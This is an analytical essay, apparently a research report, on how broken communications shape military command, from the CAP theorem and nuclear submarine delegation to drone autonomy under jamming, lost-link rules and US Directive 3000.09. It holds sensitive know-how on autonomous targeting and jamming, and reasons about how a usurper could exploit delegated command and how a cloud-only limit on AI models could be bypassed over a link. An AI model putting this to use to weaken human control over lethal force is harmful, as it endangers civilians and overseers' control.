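The proof needs only two computers, A and B, which both store the entry "artillery on". The link between them fails, and headquarters changes the entry at A to "artillery off". The company then requests the entry from B. B has received nothing from A, so it is in the same state as if nobody had changed the entry. If B answers, it has to answer "on", which is wrong. If it waits for the link and the link never returns, it never answers. A better program can't help, because B has no information about the change.

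During a partition, a system can't both keep every part consistent and let every part keep acting. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) notes that an algorithm that makes replicated data look like a single copy may have to delay operations until the partition ends. A missile battery that holds fire until it hears from headquarters accepts this delay, while a company that acts on its commander's intent keeps operating and accepts that its information may be out of date.

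Either choice can be temporary or partial. According to Wikipedia's *CAP theorem*, Brewer explained in 2012 that designers have to give up consistency or availability only while a partition lasts. Gilbert and Lynch add that a system guaranteeing one property can still provide the other as well as circumstances allow. An army could likewise let a cut-off battery shoot down incoming missiles but make it wait before attacking a city.

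The analogy fails in several places. An officer who knows the purpose can often guess what headquarters would have written, but B can't. Two companies that both know they are protecting the supply road may choose compatible actions without communicating. They also don't need perfect consistency, as long as they don't shoot at each other or leave the road unguarded. A commander can make that more likely by giving each company its own stretch of the road.

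Computers have an advantage once the link returns, because they can often merge or correct conflicting entries, whereas nobody can undo a missile strike.

The theorem also assumes that the computers follow their instructions honestly. In a takeover, the latest order from headquarters may be the dangerous one. Units that wait for orders would then be safe while the link was down, but they would be back under the usurper's control if they simply obeyed when it returned.

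### Nuclear submarines: always and never

Governments face a similar choice with nuclear weapons. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they order a launch and never to be usable without their order, which the American political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "always/never" dilemma. Under what he calls assertive control, leaders keep the means of launching out of the military's hands, for instance by holding the codes that unlock the weapons. Under delegative control, commanders have those means, and sometimes also the authority to launch.

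Assertive control makes an unauthorised launch harder, but it also means an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing the leaders or cutting their links. Delegative control has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Gilbert and Lynch describe the CAP theorem as one case of a wider trade-off between safety (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). Feaver's "never" requires safety, and his "always" requires liveness.

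Ballistic-missile submarines have pushed governments towards delegation, because a submarine survives by hiding. Under water it can receive short, slow messages at very low radio frequencies, but it rarely replies because transmitting could reveal its position. For most of the Cold War, US missile submarines had no lock that needed an outside code, so a crew could physically launch if enough members cooperated, although they had no authority to do so without a valid order. The United States added such a lock in the 1990s, which moved the submarines towards assertive control.

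Britain still delegates more authority to its submarine captains. Its submarines need no outside code to launch their missiles, and each carries a sealed letter from the prime minister for the captain to open if an attack appears to have destroyed the government. The letter gives the captain orders to follow after contact ends. The options reportedly include ordering the captain to retaliate, ordering the captain not to, and letting the captain decide.

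In both navies, several people must agree to a launch, which is the form of divided authority that hinders misuse. Mission command mostly gives people in ordinary units the right to act alone.

### Two opposite predictions about networks

Milley expected future wars to force armies to delegate. In 2017 he called the US Army over-centralised and said that junior leaders might be unable to reach headquarters "even if they wanted to". In *Strategic Inflection Point* (Milley, 2023), written when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he predicted small, dispersed, nearly autonomous units and argued that leaders who micromanaged would be ineffective.

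*More than Half the Battle* (Dougherty, 2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, gives a more detailed case. Dougherty's team ran more than ten wargames set around 2030. The Chinese and Russian teams usually began with scripted attacks on US information and command systems, and they gained an enormous advantage in nearly every scenario where the US team used current concepts. Once the US team had lost the fight for information, it often couldn't recover.

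Dougherty concludes that the Pentagon should stop trying to regain superior information and instead aim for "degradation dominance", which means fighting well enough with damaged networks while doing proportional damage to the enemy's. The force that copes better with confusion would then have the advantage. He recommends mission command, direct links between units and regular training with poor information.

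The wargames are better evidence for the problem he describes than for his solution. Players lost when an enemy disrupted a network they depended on, but the account of the games includes no win by a decentralised US team. He says that the lessons from the games, together with computer modelling, suggest a feasible path. One of his proposals is to accept "good enough" targeting against low-value targets in contested environments, which would probably lead to more mistaken attacks.

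When the links work, they tend to move decisions up the chain of command. In Breaking Defense's *Let Leaders Off The Electronic Leash* (2017), an Army War College faculty member describes four-star generals who watched a platoon on drone video and asked for its radio frequency, but had also known a commander who set the limits and told subordinates to work out the rest. Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* says easy communications have moved decisions several levels above where they belong.

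McGiffin (2024), in *Mission (Command) Complete*, asks whether mission command will still be relevant. In his account, armies delegated because headquarters were too far from the fighting to see it and respond in time. A network that sends sensor data straight to a senior commander, with AI to analyse it, removes much of that delay. He argues that this would make the headquarters in between "extraneous and cumbersome", and that autonomous platforms may begin to replace subordinate units and shift command back up the chain.

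McGiffin, a US Army captain, mentions that an enemy can exploit every component of a battle network. But his argument for centralising depends on the network working, and he doesn't explain how a senior commander would direct the force if the network failed. He and Milley could each be right about a different stage of the same war. A general might run the platoons on the first day and lose contact with them on the second. The platoons would then have to make their own decisions, which their generals had stopped letting them practise.

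The Army's Next Generation Command and Control gives every level from soldier to corps modern applications and AI, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). These tools could help a platoon leader decide alone or a general decide for the platoon.

Punishment also teaches officers to wait for permission. Milley said of subordinates who have to achieve their commander's purpose, "If they fail, you fire them." Another War College teacher asked Breaking Defense whether the Army would stand by an officer who lost contact, used initiative and caused a friendly-fire incident. Retired colonels Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell drew on 52 student research projects for an article in War Room, an Army War College journal. They blamed low trust and risk aversion for the Army's failure to practise mission command at its home bases, but they think leaders give up control more easily in the field, where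 units are kilometres apart. The evidence is mostly officers' opinions, but it casts doubt on whether every unit trained in mission command would use it.

### Chinese units and the officer who shares command

Dougherty reports that China and Russia have increasingly centralised and automated command to coordinate fast attacks in the first days of a war. He expects this to make them cope less well with confusion. But his field is US strategy and wargaming, so specialists who work from Chinese military writing are a better guide to how Chinese units would behave.

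The former US Army attaché Dennis Blasko has drawn attention to the "five incapables", a slogan the Chinese military press uses to criticise some officers. These officers supposedly can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Mission command requires nearly the same abilities. The press may exaggerate the problem to encourage harder training, and its complaints also show that Chinese leaders want officers who can make decisions. But if the criticism is even partly fair, more Chinese units than American ones would probably wait for orders when cut off.

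Chinese units also have political officers who share responsibility with the commander, and Communist Party committees that discuss major decisions. A commander who wanted to misuse a cut-off unit would therefore have to win over or remove at least one other person. This protects much less against someone who had taken control of the Party's channel to the unit, because both officers take direction from the Party.

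### Would the captains refuse?

If people still control the weapons, a takeover needs many of them to cooperate. Each of them might doubt the order and refuse it. Whether this helps prevent a takeover depends on how likely they are to obey and whether they decide independently.

Suppose a usurper needs at least six of ten battalions, and each commander has a 30% chance of obeying. If all ten rely on the same report, so that they all obey or all refuse, the usurper has a 30% chance of success. If they decide independently, the chance falls to about 5%. Independence helps here because most of the commanders would probably refuse. If each had a 70% chance of obeying, deciding independently would raise the usurper's chance from 70% to about 85%.

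There is good reason to worry that most would not. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, about two-thirds of volunteers gave what they thought were severe electric shocks when an experimenter in the room told them to continue. Only about a fifth did so when he gave his instructions by telephone, and a tenth when two apparent fellow volunteers refused first. The volunteers were civilians in a laboratory, and critics suspect that some saw through the deception. Soldiers are trained more strongly to obey, but the law also requires them to refuse clearly illegal orders.

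If the pattern holds for soldiers, broken links would have mixed effects on obedience. A distant or silent superior would be easier to disobey, but a captain who couldn't hear that other battalions had refused wouldn't be encouraged by their example.

Mission command supports refusal less than the phrase "disciplined disobedience" suggests. Milley wanted subordinates to disobey a specific task when that was needed to achieve the commander's purpose. He also said, as quoted by War on the Rocks, that an officer who disobeys must be "morally and ethically correct". But the officer who goes to Hill 102 is still pursuing the commander's purpose, and an officer who rejects that purpose has to rely on law and conscience.

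An officer who knows the real purpose of a mission may notice that a forged order doesn't fit it, but can't check with headquarters if jamming has cut the return link. A submarine crew can authenticate a launch order without replying, by comparing it with codes on board. But a usurper who has captured the legitimate command system could send an order with the right codes.

Someone who forged a believable commander's intent, such as "mutinous troops are attacking the capital, so stop them", would need to control even less. Loyal officers would work out the details themselves and continue after losing contact, as mission command trains them to do. If the same intent were written into a machine, there would be no officer carrying it out who might doubt it.

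The last problem is that officers who judge separately can still make the same mistake. The Army's manual treats shared understanding as a condition for delegation, since units that see the situation the same way coordinate better. But the same false report can then mislead all of them, as outdated data seems to have misled the people who reviewed the Minab school.

Local observation is the best protection against this, and it is also the manual's main reason for trusting subordinates. An infantry company ordered to fire on "mutinous troops" may see that they are unarmed civilians, whatever the network shows. A missile crew firing at coordinates hundreds of kilometres away cannot see the target, and could object only if somebody told it what was there.

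## Edge autonomy: whether jamming forces decisions onto the machine

An army can train officers to act without orders, but a drone that loses its operator needs software to do the operator's work, which includes steering and choosing targets. Jamming has already pushed Ukraine and Russia to automate much of the steering. Jamming gives them less reason to automate the choice of target, because a person can often make that choice before the link fails or use a link the enemy can't jam.

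### Five functions and the inputs they replace

Edge autonomy consists of several functions, each of which replaces something that a drone would otherwise have to receive from outside.

| Function | Outside input it replaces | Most advanced use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Positioning signals such as GPS | Combat |
| Guidance onto a target that a person chose | The pilot's steering in the final approach | Combat, on a large scale since 2025 |
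| Search for and selection of targets | The operator's judgement of what to attack | Tests, and a few reported combat cases |
| Coordination between vehicles | Instructions from a separate operator for each vehicle | Flight tests and small experiments in Ukraine |
| Mission replanning | New orders when threats or targets change | Flight tests |

A drone that can navigate and steer itself onto a target still attacks only what a person chose, unless it also selects targets, which it can do even when its radio works perfectly. Software that coordinates drones or changes their plans may or may not choose the target. Sending three drones around a radar leaves that choice to a person, but sending them after a newly discovered truck may not.

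### Finding the way without satellites

Ukraine's long-range strike drones have to cross a strip of jammers about 60 km wide along the Russian border. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, describes how some of them do this with an onboard computer, which works out the drone's position by matching its sensor data to satellite images and terrain data that the crew loaded before launch.

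Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, based the study on dozens of interviews with officers, officials and manufacturers. They said these flights involve a lot of human work. An operator of the Lyutyi, a long-range drone reportedly responsible for most successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, receives a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages. The drone's final approach is still mainly manual.

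Small drones are harder to equip this way. The US company Skydio makes a drone that estimates its movement from six cameras. At first this worked only below 30 metres, because the cameras picked out too few distinct features on the ground from higher up. Skydio has since raised the limit to 300 metres.

Shield AI, another US company, tested its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft in Ukraine in 2024 with seven jammers running at once. The aircraft passed the test, then flew about 95 km into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery. It sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike, so its link to people must have worked at least some of the time. An aircraft can use software in place of GPS and still have a human operator.

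### The last kilometre

Most short-range attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Guidance software takes over the steering in the last part of the flight. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system that CSIS describes, the pilot flies towards the target area and watches an on-screen measure of interference. If jamming gets worse, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then finds a target on the video and locks on to it, and the software steers the drone into it.

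This lets the pilot choose a target before the drone reaches Russia's portable jammers, which protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. ZIR, another Ukrainian system, can lock on from 1 km away. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover that kilometre and spends about the last 7 to 11 seconds inside the jammed area. The pilot has already chosen the target, but can't call off the attack then if a bus pulls up beside it.

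Guidance also helps when nobody is jamming. A pilot's video can arrive two or three seconds late, and a truck travelling at 64 km/h, the maximum target speed for ZIR, moves 36 to 53 metres in that time.

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about one in 200 of the drones it contracted for that year. The newsletter Trench Art reports that AI guidance spread to FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and to bigger fixed-wing drones in 2026. The Strategist credits such drones with helping disrupt Russian supply lines more than 100 km behind the front. Russia has similar weapons. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik in May 2025 and say it can strike on its own after an operator picks the target.

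### What the hit rates can show

Bondar's interviewees put the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. These figures are practitioners' estimates, not results from a controlled trial, though several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on them.

If every drone has the same independent chance $p$ of success, a hit takes $1/p$ drones on average, so the estimates imply a fall from 5–10 drones per hit to about 1.3 or 1.4. CSIS similarly compares eight or nine drones per target with one or two. A hit here means landing within a "reasonable radius", which may damage a tank without destroying it.

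These numbers reflect pilot error, late video, moving targets, and hills that block the radio as well as jamming, though they are often treated as a measure of jamming alone. If guidance helped only against jamming, a rise in the success rate from 15 to 75 percent would mean that jamming had been stopping about four in five of the drones that could otherwise have hit. The true share is probably well below that, because highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, which suggests that many of the other pilots' failures come from lack of skill. Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfered with its drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the country's drone forces at the time.

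Armies also have a financial reason to automate. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Steckler (2026) reports that one Ukrainian company's guidance module costs $300. If the drone itself costs $500, each hit costs about $3,300 at a 15% success rate without the module, and about $1,070 at a 75% success rate with it. But a pilot who already hits half the time spends $1,000 per hit without the module, so buying it would save nothing.

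But pilots that good are scarce. Soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs roughly three months to become minimally effective, while Bondar found that people can learn to use the autonomous features in a day or less. So Ukraine would have good reason to buy guidance modules even if Russia stopped jamming.

None of this amounts to full autonomy. Bondar found in 2025 that fielded systems typically didn't find, select and attack targets on their own. Defense Daily reported that she also told a webinar that technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention had not yet lived up to its promise. In an October 2026 interview with Independence Avenue Media, she said drones that can carry out tasks without an operator link could be one of Ukraine's advantages. These views are compatible because a drone can finish an attack without a link after a person has chosen the target.

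### Drones that choose their own targets

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators concluded that it had chosen its own final target, according to a New York Times report cited in TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. The drone carried a small computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, and had no radio antenna. LB.ua adds that the computer held images of the terrain and code listing the types of target the drone could recognise and attack.

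The missing antenna shows only that nobody steered the drone by radio. A drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need an antenna, nor would one controlled through a fibre-optic cable, although investigators would expect to find the cable. The list of target types is better evidence that the software selected the target. The investigators work for one side in the war, so an independent examination of the wreckage would help verify their findings.

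A CSIS analysis, summarised in Verkkouutiset's *Venäjän drooneissa iso muutos*, concludes that Russia may already have fielded fully autonomous drones. Ukrainian technicians found some drones that lacked the parts needed for remote control but had enough computing power to recognise targets. However, a Ukrainian interviewee told LB.ua in October 2026 that it was hard to call this mass use, though he said he didn't have the full picture.

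Other accounts put such weapons further off. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that all uncrewed systems still needed at least one human pilot. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes full autonomy as "well out of reach", partly because of hardware. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard calls what exists "task-level autonomy", meaning functions such as tracking and final guidance.

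Part of this disagreement is about how reliably the machine has to choose targets. ZIR can recognise infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, but recognising a minivan doesn't reveal whether soldiers or a family are inside. Software also has to distinguish a working tank from one already destroyed. It may not be able to make these judgements reliably for years. With existing technology, though, an army that accepts mistakes could send out a drone that attacks anything resembling a truck.

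### A team of aircraft on a 50-kilobit link

The most detailed public tests of coordination and replanning come from CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. At the time, most uncrewed aircraft needed at least one operator each. According to DARPA's *CODE*, the programme aimed to put a group of aircraft under one supervisor, who would approve or reject the joint actions they recommended.

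CODE's developers were to count on a link back to the human commander of no more than 50 kilobits a second, according to the military analyst Paul Scharre in Atherton's *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*. He estimated that this could carry a snapshot of a military object about every other second. That allows up to 100,000 bits per picture, while sharp video at 5 Mbit/s would need 100 times the link's capacity. If six aircraft shared the link, each could send a picture about every 12 seconds.

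A commander can't fly an aircraft from such pictures, but can look at one and approve or refuse an attack. With a 50-kilobit limit, the machine therefore has to handle flying and coordination, but a person can still decide what to attack.

DARPA also tested what happened with no link to the commander. *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a three-week test series in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. When the testers cut communications and GPS, the aircraft continued to search for targets and engage them in simulation, including "pop-up" targets that weren't in the plan. In those runs, the software selected targets within objectives that a commander had set.

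In CODE's final demonstration in February 2019, six Tigershark drones flew with as many as 14 virtual aircraft against virtual threats, according to DARPA (2019). Before CODE, an aircraft that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission, but the aircraft in the demonstration could share information and respond to new threats. The Navy then took over the software. The Tigersharks had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. The tests show that the functions could work together on a range, but not how well they would identify real targets that were trying to hide.

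L3Harris (2026) announced a newer test with a narrower purpose on July 16. The company had flown its system for sharing data on electronic threats together with Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software. Several uncrewed aircraft detected threats and shared what they found. Hivemind, running on a small aircraft called Green Wolf, then rerouted the trailing aircraft through a safe zone without human input.

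Here the software replanned a route. The company doesn't claim that the software chose any targets, or that anyone jammed the links between the aircraft. Such jamming would be a much harder test, because the following aircraft depended on data from those ahead. Teams of drones need links to one another even when they don't need an operator. These links can be short, which makes them harder to jam, but without them each aircraft would have only what it could detect itself.

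Combat use of drone swarms remains limited. In 2025, CSIS found only small experiments with them in Ukraine. Steckler reports that in January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian drone company, called the state of swarming "overstated."

### Ways to keep a person in control

If jamming truly forced decisions onto machines, armies would have no workable alternative. Ukraine and Russia have found several.

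The most direct way around jamming is to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin cable behind it that carries video one way and commands the other, so radio jamming can't block either. The cable also works when a hill stands between the drone and its pilot. Russia adopted these drones first, after senior Ukrainians had dismissed them as low-tech, and Steckler says that a growing number of drones in Ukraine now use them. A Ukrainian fibre-optic model won the first phase of a Pentagon drone competition with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten ahead of the runner-up. But the drone has to carry its cable, which limits its range and payload, and the cable can snag or break.

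A better radio can also keep the pilot in control. Skydio's older X2 drone used fixed frequencies and did badly against Russian jamming in 2022, so the company built a successor that resists it. The radios in the Vector reconnaissance drones made by the German company Quantum Systems search for a clear frequency when the enemy jams the current one. Relays also help. Russia invested more in mesh networks after it lost Starlink, according to The Strategist.

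An army can also accept losing drones to jamming. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, so it can afford many failures. If each hit takes ten drones, a hit costs $5,000 with $500 drones and about $1 million with the American Switchblade, which costs about $100,000. Armies that buy expensive drones therefore have a stronger reason to automate them.

How well these alternatives work depends mainly on where the target is and whether it moves.

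| Situation | How a person can still choose the target | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Factory far behind the front | Choose it before launch | Navigate and recognise the factory |
| Tank with a short-range jammer | Lock on from outside the jammed area | Steer for the last seconds |
| Truck near the front, under wide-area jamming | Watch through a fibre-optic cable | Very little |
| Truck far behind the front, under wide-area jamming | Use a relay or a resistant radio, if either gets through | Find and select the truck if neither does |

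Jamming comes closest to forcing the decision onto the machine in the last case. The truck may have moved since anyone saw it, no cable reaches that far, and the pilot may have no video when the drone arrives. Even then, the army could attack a bridge on the truck's route instead, or not attack at all. Commanders who badly want to hit the truck may not see these as real choices.

Pressure to move decisions onto the machine may be growing. The Ukrainian official Kyrylo Budanov has said that both sides are reaching the limits of their existing control systems, according to 24 Канал. He said Ukraine was preparing drones that could recognise targets, manoeuvre and attack almost without an operator. He was advertising a "surprise" for Russia, so his remarks are better evidence of what Ukraine wants than of what it can field.

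### What slows adoption

Militaries that want autonomous weapons still have to make them work. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, lists eight kinds of barrier to military AI, including technical problems, military culture, manufacturing, testing and human oversight. The technical problems are the most relevant to jamming. The best object-detection models on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than laboratory versions, and better sensors and processors add weight and use power. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

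American institutions further slow the adoption of autonomous systems and military AI. The Pentagon's Replicator programme planned to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, which had struggled against jamming in Ukraine. During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat.

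Steckler expects a total war with a peer such as China to reduce most of these barriers. Leaders would approve money faster and shorten reviews. Ukraine, for example, has cut its testing and approval of uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Jamming would also be heaviest in such a war, so institutional checks on handing decisions to machines would be weakest when militaries had the most reason to do so. The technical problems would take longer to solve, so armies might field weapons that choose targets before the weapons can do this well.

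Larger platforms will probably achieve capable autonomy first. Steckler thinks a large aircraft such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed wingman for fighters, can probably soon carry enough sensors and computing power for it, while small expendable drones need significant breakthroughs. Jamming could then leave armies with many cheap drones that people control and fewer, more powerful aircraft that need less human control.

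### Large models on board and in the cloud

Most drones that recognise targets use small vision models trained on a fixed list of objects. Large language models can read orders and reason about unfamiliar situations, so they could replace more of an officer's judgement. The US military uses them in targeting software. An official cited by Steckler said computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude to the Maven system raised it to 5,000.

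Putting such a model on a small drone is much harder. Steckler reports that reasoning models on drones take far too long to reach decisions in battle, and a rough calculation shows why. A modest model with 7 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes, and the computer has to read all of it from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word). If the memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second, the model produces at most about 29 tokens a second, so 300 tokens take more than ten seconds. A drone at 100 km/h flies almost 300 metres in that time. The delay would matter much less to an aircraft with ten minutes to choose a new route. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes, far more memory than a small drone's computer has.

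Developers of the largest models can keep them in data centres and let customers use them only over a link. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), last updated on March 2, says the company provides its models to the US defence department only through the cloud, not on edge devices, where somebody might use them for autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI also controls the safety software around the models and assigns its own cleared staff to the work.

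The published terms therefore exclude edge devices, but the contract clause that OpenAI quotes on weapons is narrower. It bars the department from letting the system independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause doesn't mention edge devices, and OpenAI doesn't define them. That could matter for the computing containers that the Pentagon wants near the front, because their servers could run a large model and direct drones over short-range radio without any drone carrying the model.

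OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment". This is true for a weapon that must keep using the model after its link fails, but not for one that stays connected. Over a link like CODE's, a drone could send a picture to a distant data centre and receive a target a few seconds later, while simpler software on board steered. Keeping the model in the cloud wouldn't prevent this, so OpenAI would have to rely on the contract and its own monitoring.

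A lost link helps to enforce the cloud-only limit, because a drone that can't reach the data centre can't consult the model. But the drone could still act on the model's earlier output, such as a search plan written before jamming cut the link. OpenAI's safety software could check that plan as the model wrote it, but couldn't stop the drone from carrying it out.

Jamming also gives a military that expects to lose its links a reason to choose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, over cloud-only ones. Ukrainian developers already build on open-source vision software, and Verkkouutiset reports that Russia adapts open Western and Chinese models for military use. If an army loaded one of these models onto a drone, the model's developer could not monitor its use or withdraw it, even if the drone's link was working.

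## Rules for a weapon that has lost contact with its operator

When a drone loses contact with its operator, it carries out a preprogrammed response called its lost-link behaviour. An enemy who knows that response can trigger it by jamming.

### Return, land or keep attacking

| Behaviour | What the enemy gains by jamming | What the machine has to do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The attack ends, and the drone may reveal its launch site | Find its way home |
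| Loiter | Time, and a target that flies in predictable circles | Hold its position and monitor its fuel |
| Land | Possibly an intact drone, with its software and codes | Find a clear place to land |
| Self-destruct | One drone fewer, without firing a shot | Avoid hurting people below |
| Continue to a chosen target | Little, unless the target can move or hide | Recognise the target and steer |
| Continue to search | Little, though decoys may attract the attack | Decide what to attack |

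Designers can combine these rules. If a reconnaissance drone has 40 minutes of fuel and is 15 minutes from home, it can loiter for up to 25 minutes in case the link returns, then fly back. Designers also have to decide how much silence counts as a lost link. If the drone turns back after five seconds, five seconds of jamming will end its mission. If it waits five minutes, it flies about another 8 km at 100 km/h on old instructions.

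A one-way attack drone has fewer options because it may lack the fuel to return, and its own side won't want it back with a live warhead. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz calls last-kilometre guidance like Ukraine's an "absolute necessity" for militaries that face heavy electronic warfare.

Horowitz adds that a weapon with such guidance may carry a library of targets it is allowed to hit. The software might use the library to keep following the tank the pilot chose, or to pick another tank if that one is gone. An observer might not be able to tell which the software had done, but US policy treats the two very differently.

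### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does.

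Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A specific group can be a particular column of tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A drone that finishes an attack on a tank its pilot locked on to is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that looks for any similar tank is autonomous.

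A single weapon can be both. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that a loitering munition, which circles until it attacks, may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed modes. For approval, the directive treats any weapon with an autonomous mode as autonomous. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

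In the 2012 edition, the Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, in the event of "degraded or lost communications", they would not select and attack anything that an authorised operator hadn't already chosen. The 2023 edition doesn't contain the sentence that stated this rule.

Other requirements partly make up for the omission. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link failed would have an autonomous mode and would normally need senior approval. But the 2023 definition depends on what the designers intend, whereas the old rule required them to ensure a result. If a drone loses its lock on one tank and attacks another by mistake, the 2023 edition treats this as a failure whose probability and consequences designers must minimise. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the new edition still lists jamming and degraded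 communications as possible causes of failure.

The 2023 edition has no separate rule for autonomous weapons that lose their link. It says a weapon should complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". Losing the link doesn't by itself trigger this requirement.

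Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to attack missile launchers inside a 10 km square between 1 and 2 p.m., and jamming cuts the link at 1:10. On a plain reading, the drone may keep searching until 2 if it can still determine its position and recognise a launcher. After that it has to stop, because it can't get further input from its operator. If refugees enter the square at 1:20, the commander may want to cancel the attack but can't reach the drone, which still has the limits it had at 1:10.

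Autonomous weapons that defend a site or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from senior review, as long as they attack only equipment and an operator supervises them. The 2023 edition extends this exemption to networked defence, in which the weapon may be away from the installation it protects, so the supervisor may need a communications link to stop it. If jamming cut that link, the weapon would presumably keep its exemption, because the definition of supervision concerns how the weapon is built.

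### A revision ordered in June 2026

A presidential memorandum has ordered an updated directive, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses the June 5 memorandum's 90-day deadline, which would have expired in early September. News coverage up to the autumn mentions no reissued text, so the 2023 edition is probably still in force.

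Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the revision the memorandum's "pivotal near-term deliverable". In a letter about the revision, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. A published rule for lost links would help prevent such manipulation only if it were safe for the enemy to know the rule.

Another Pentagon document points towards less direct human control. In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A person can monitor a weapon only while it can send data back. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't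 guarantee this.

It is also unclear how well the Pentagon would apply a better rule. GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, not all of them weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The division that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The directive is separate from those guidelines, but it also calls for monitoring, so that the services notice when changes on the battlefield require new tests.

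### The UN talks and limits that work without a link

Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2017, under a treaty on conventional weapons. They decide by consensus, so one country can block a text. In their 2023 report, they agreed that states should limit the types of target such weapons can attack and the duration, area and scale of their use. The experts have since worked on a "rolling text", a draft they revise between sessions. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, report that the September 2024 version emphasises human control. Some states also want operators to be able to deactivate a weapon after launch.

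The experts' mandate runs until the treaty's review conference in November 2026. In March of that year, the Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote that international forums still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

Jamming would affect some of these safeguards more than others. An order to deactivate needs a link, though possibly only a brief one. At 100 bits a second, a two-second link can carry 200 bits, enough for a short coded recall. A drone could also deactivate itself without a link when a timer runs out.

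An area limit works only if the drone can determine its position, and an enemy who jams the operator's link will often jam satellite navigation too. If the drone's position estimate drifts by 2% of the distance flown, it could be off by 600 metres after 30 km, so the drone would have to stay at least 600 metres inside the boundary to be sure of not crossing it. A time limit also helps, because a drone that flies at 100 km/h and has 12 minutes left can't get more than 20 km away.

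A commander who expects jamming has to exercise most human control before launch, by setting a short operating time, a small area and a narrow set of targets. These limits make the weapon less useful against anything that moves, so commanders will be tempted to set wide ones.

### Permissions that go quickly and come back slowly

A weapon's link to its operator can fail and return many times in one flight. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed a rule for this in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. The rule concerns the weapon's permission state, the set of actions its software may take without new human input.

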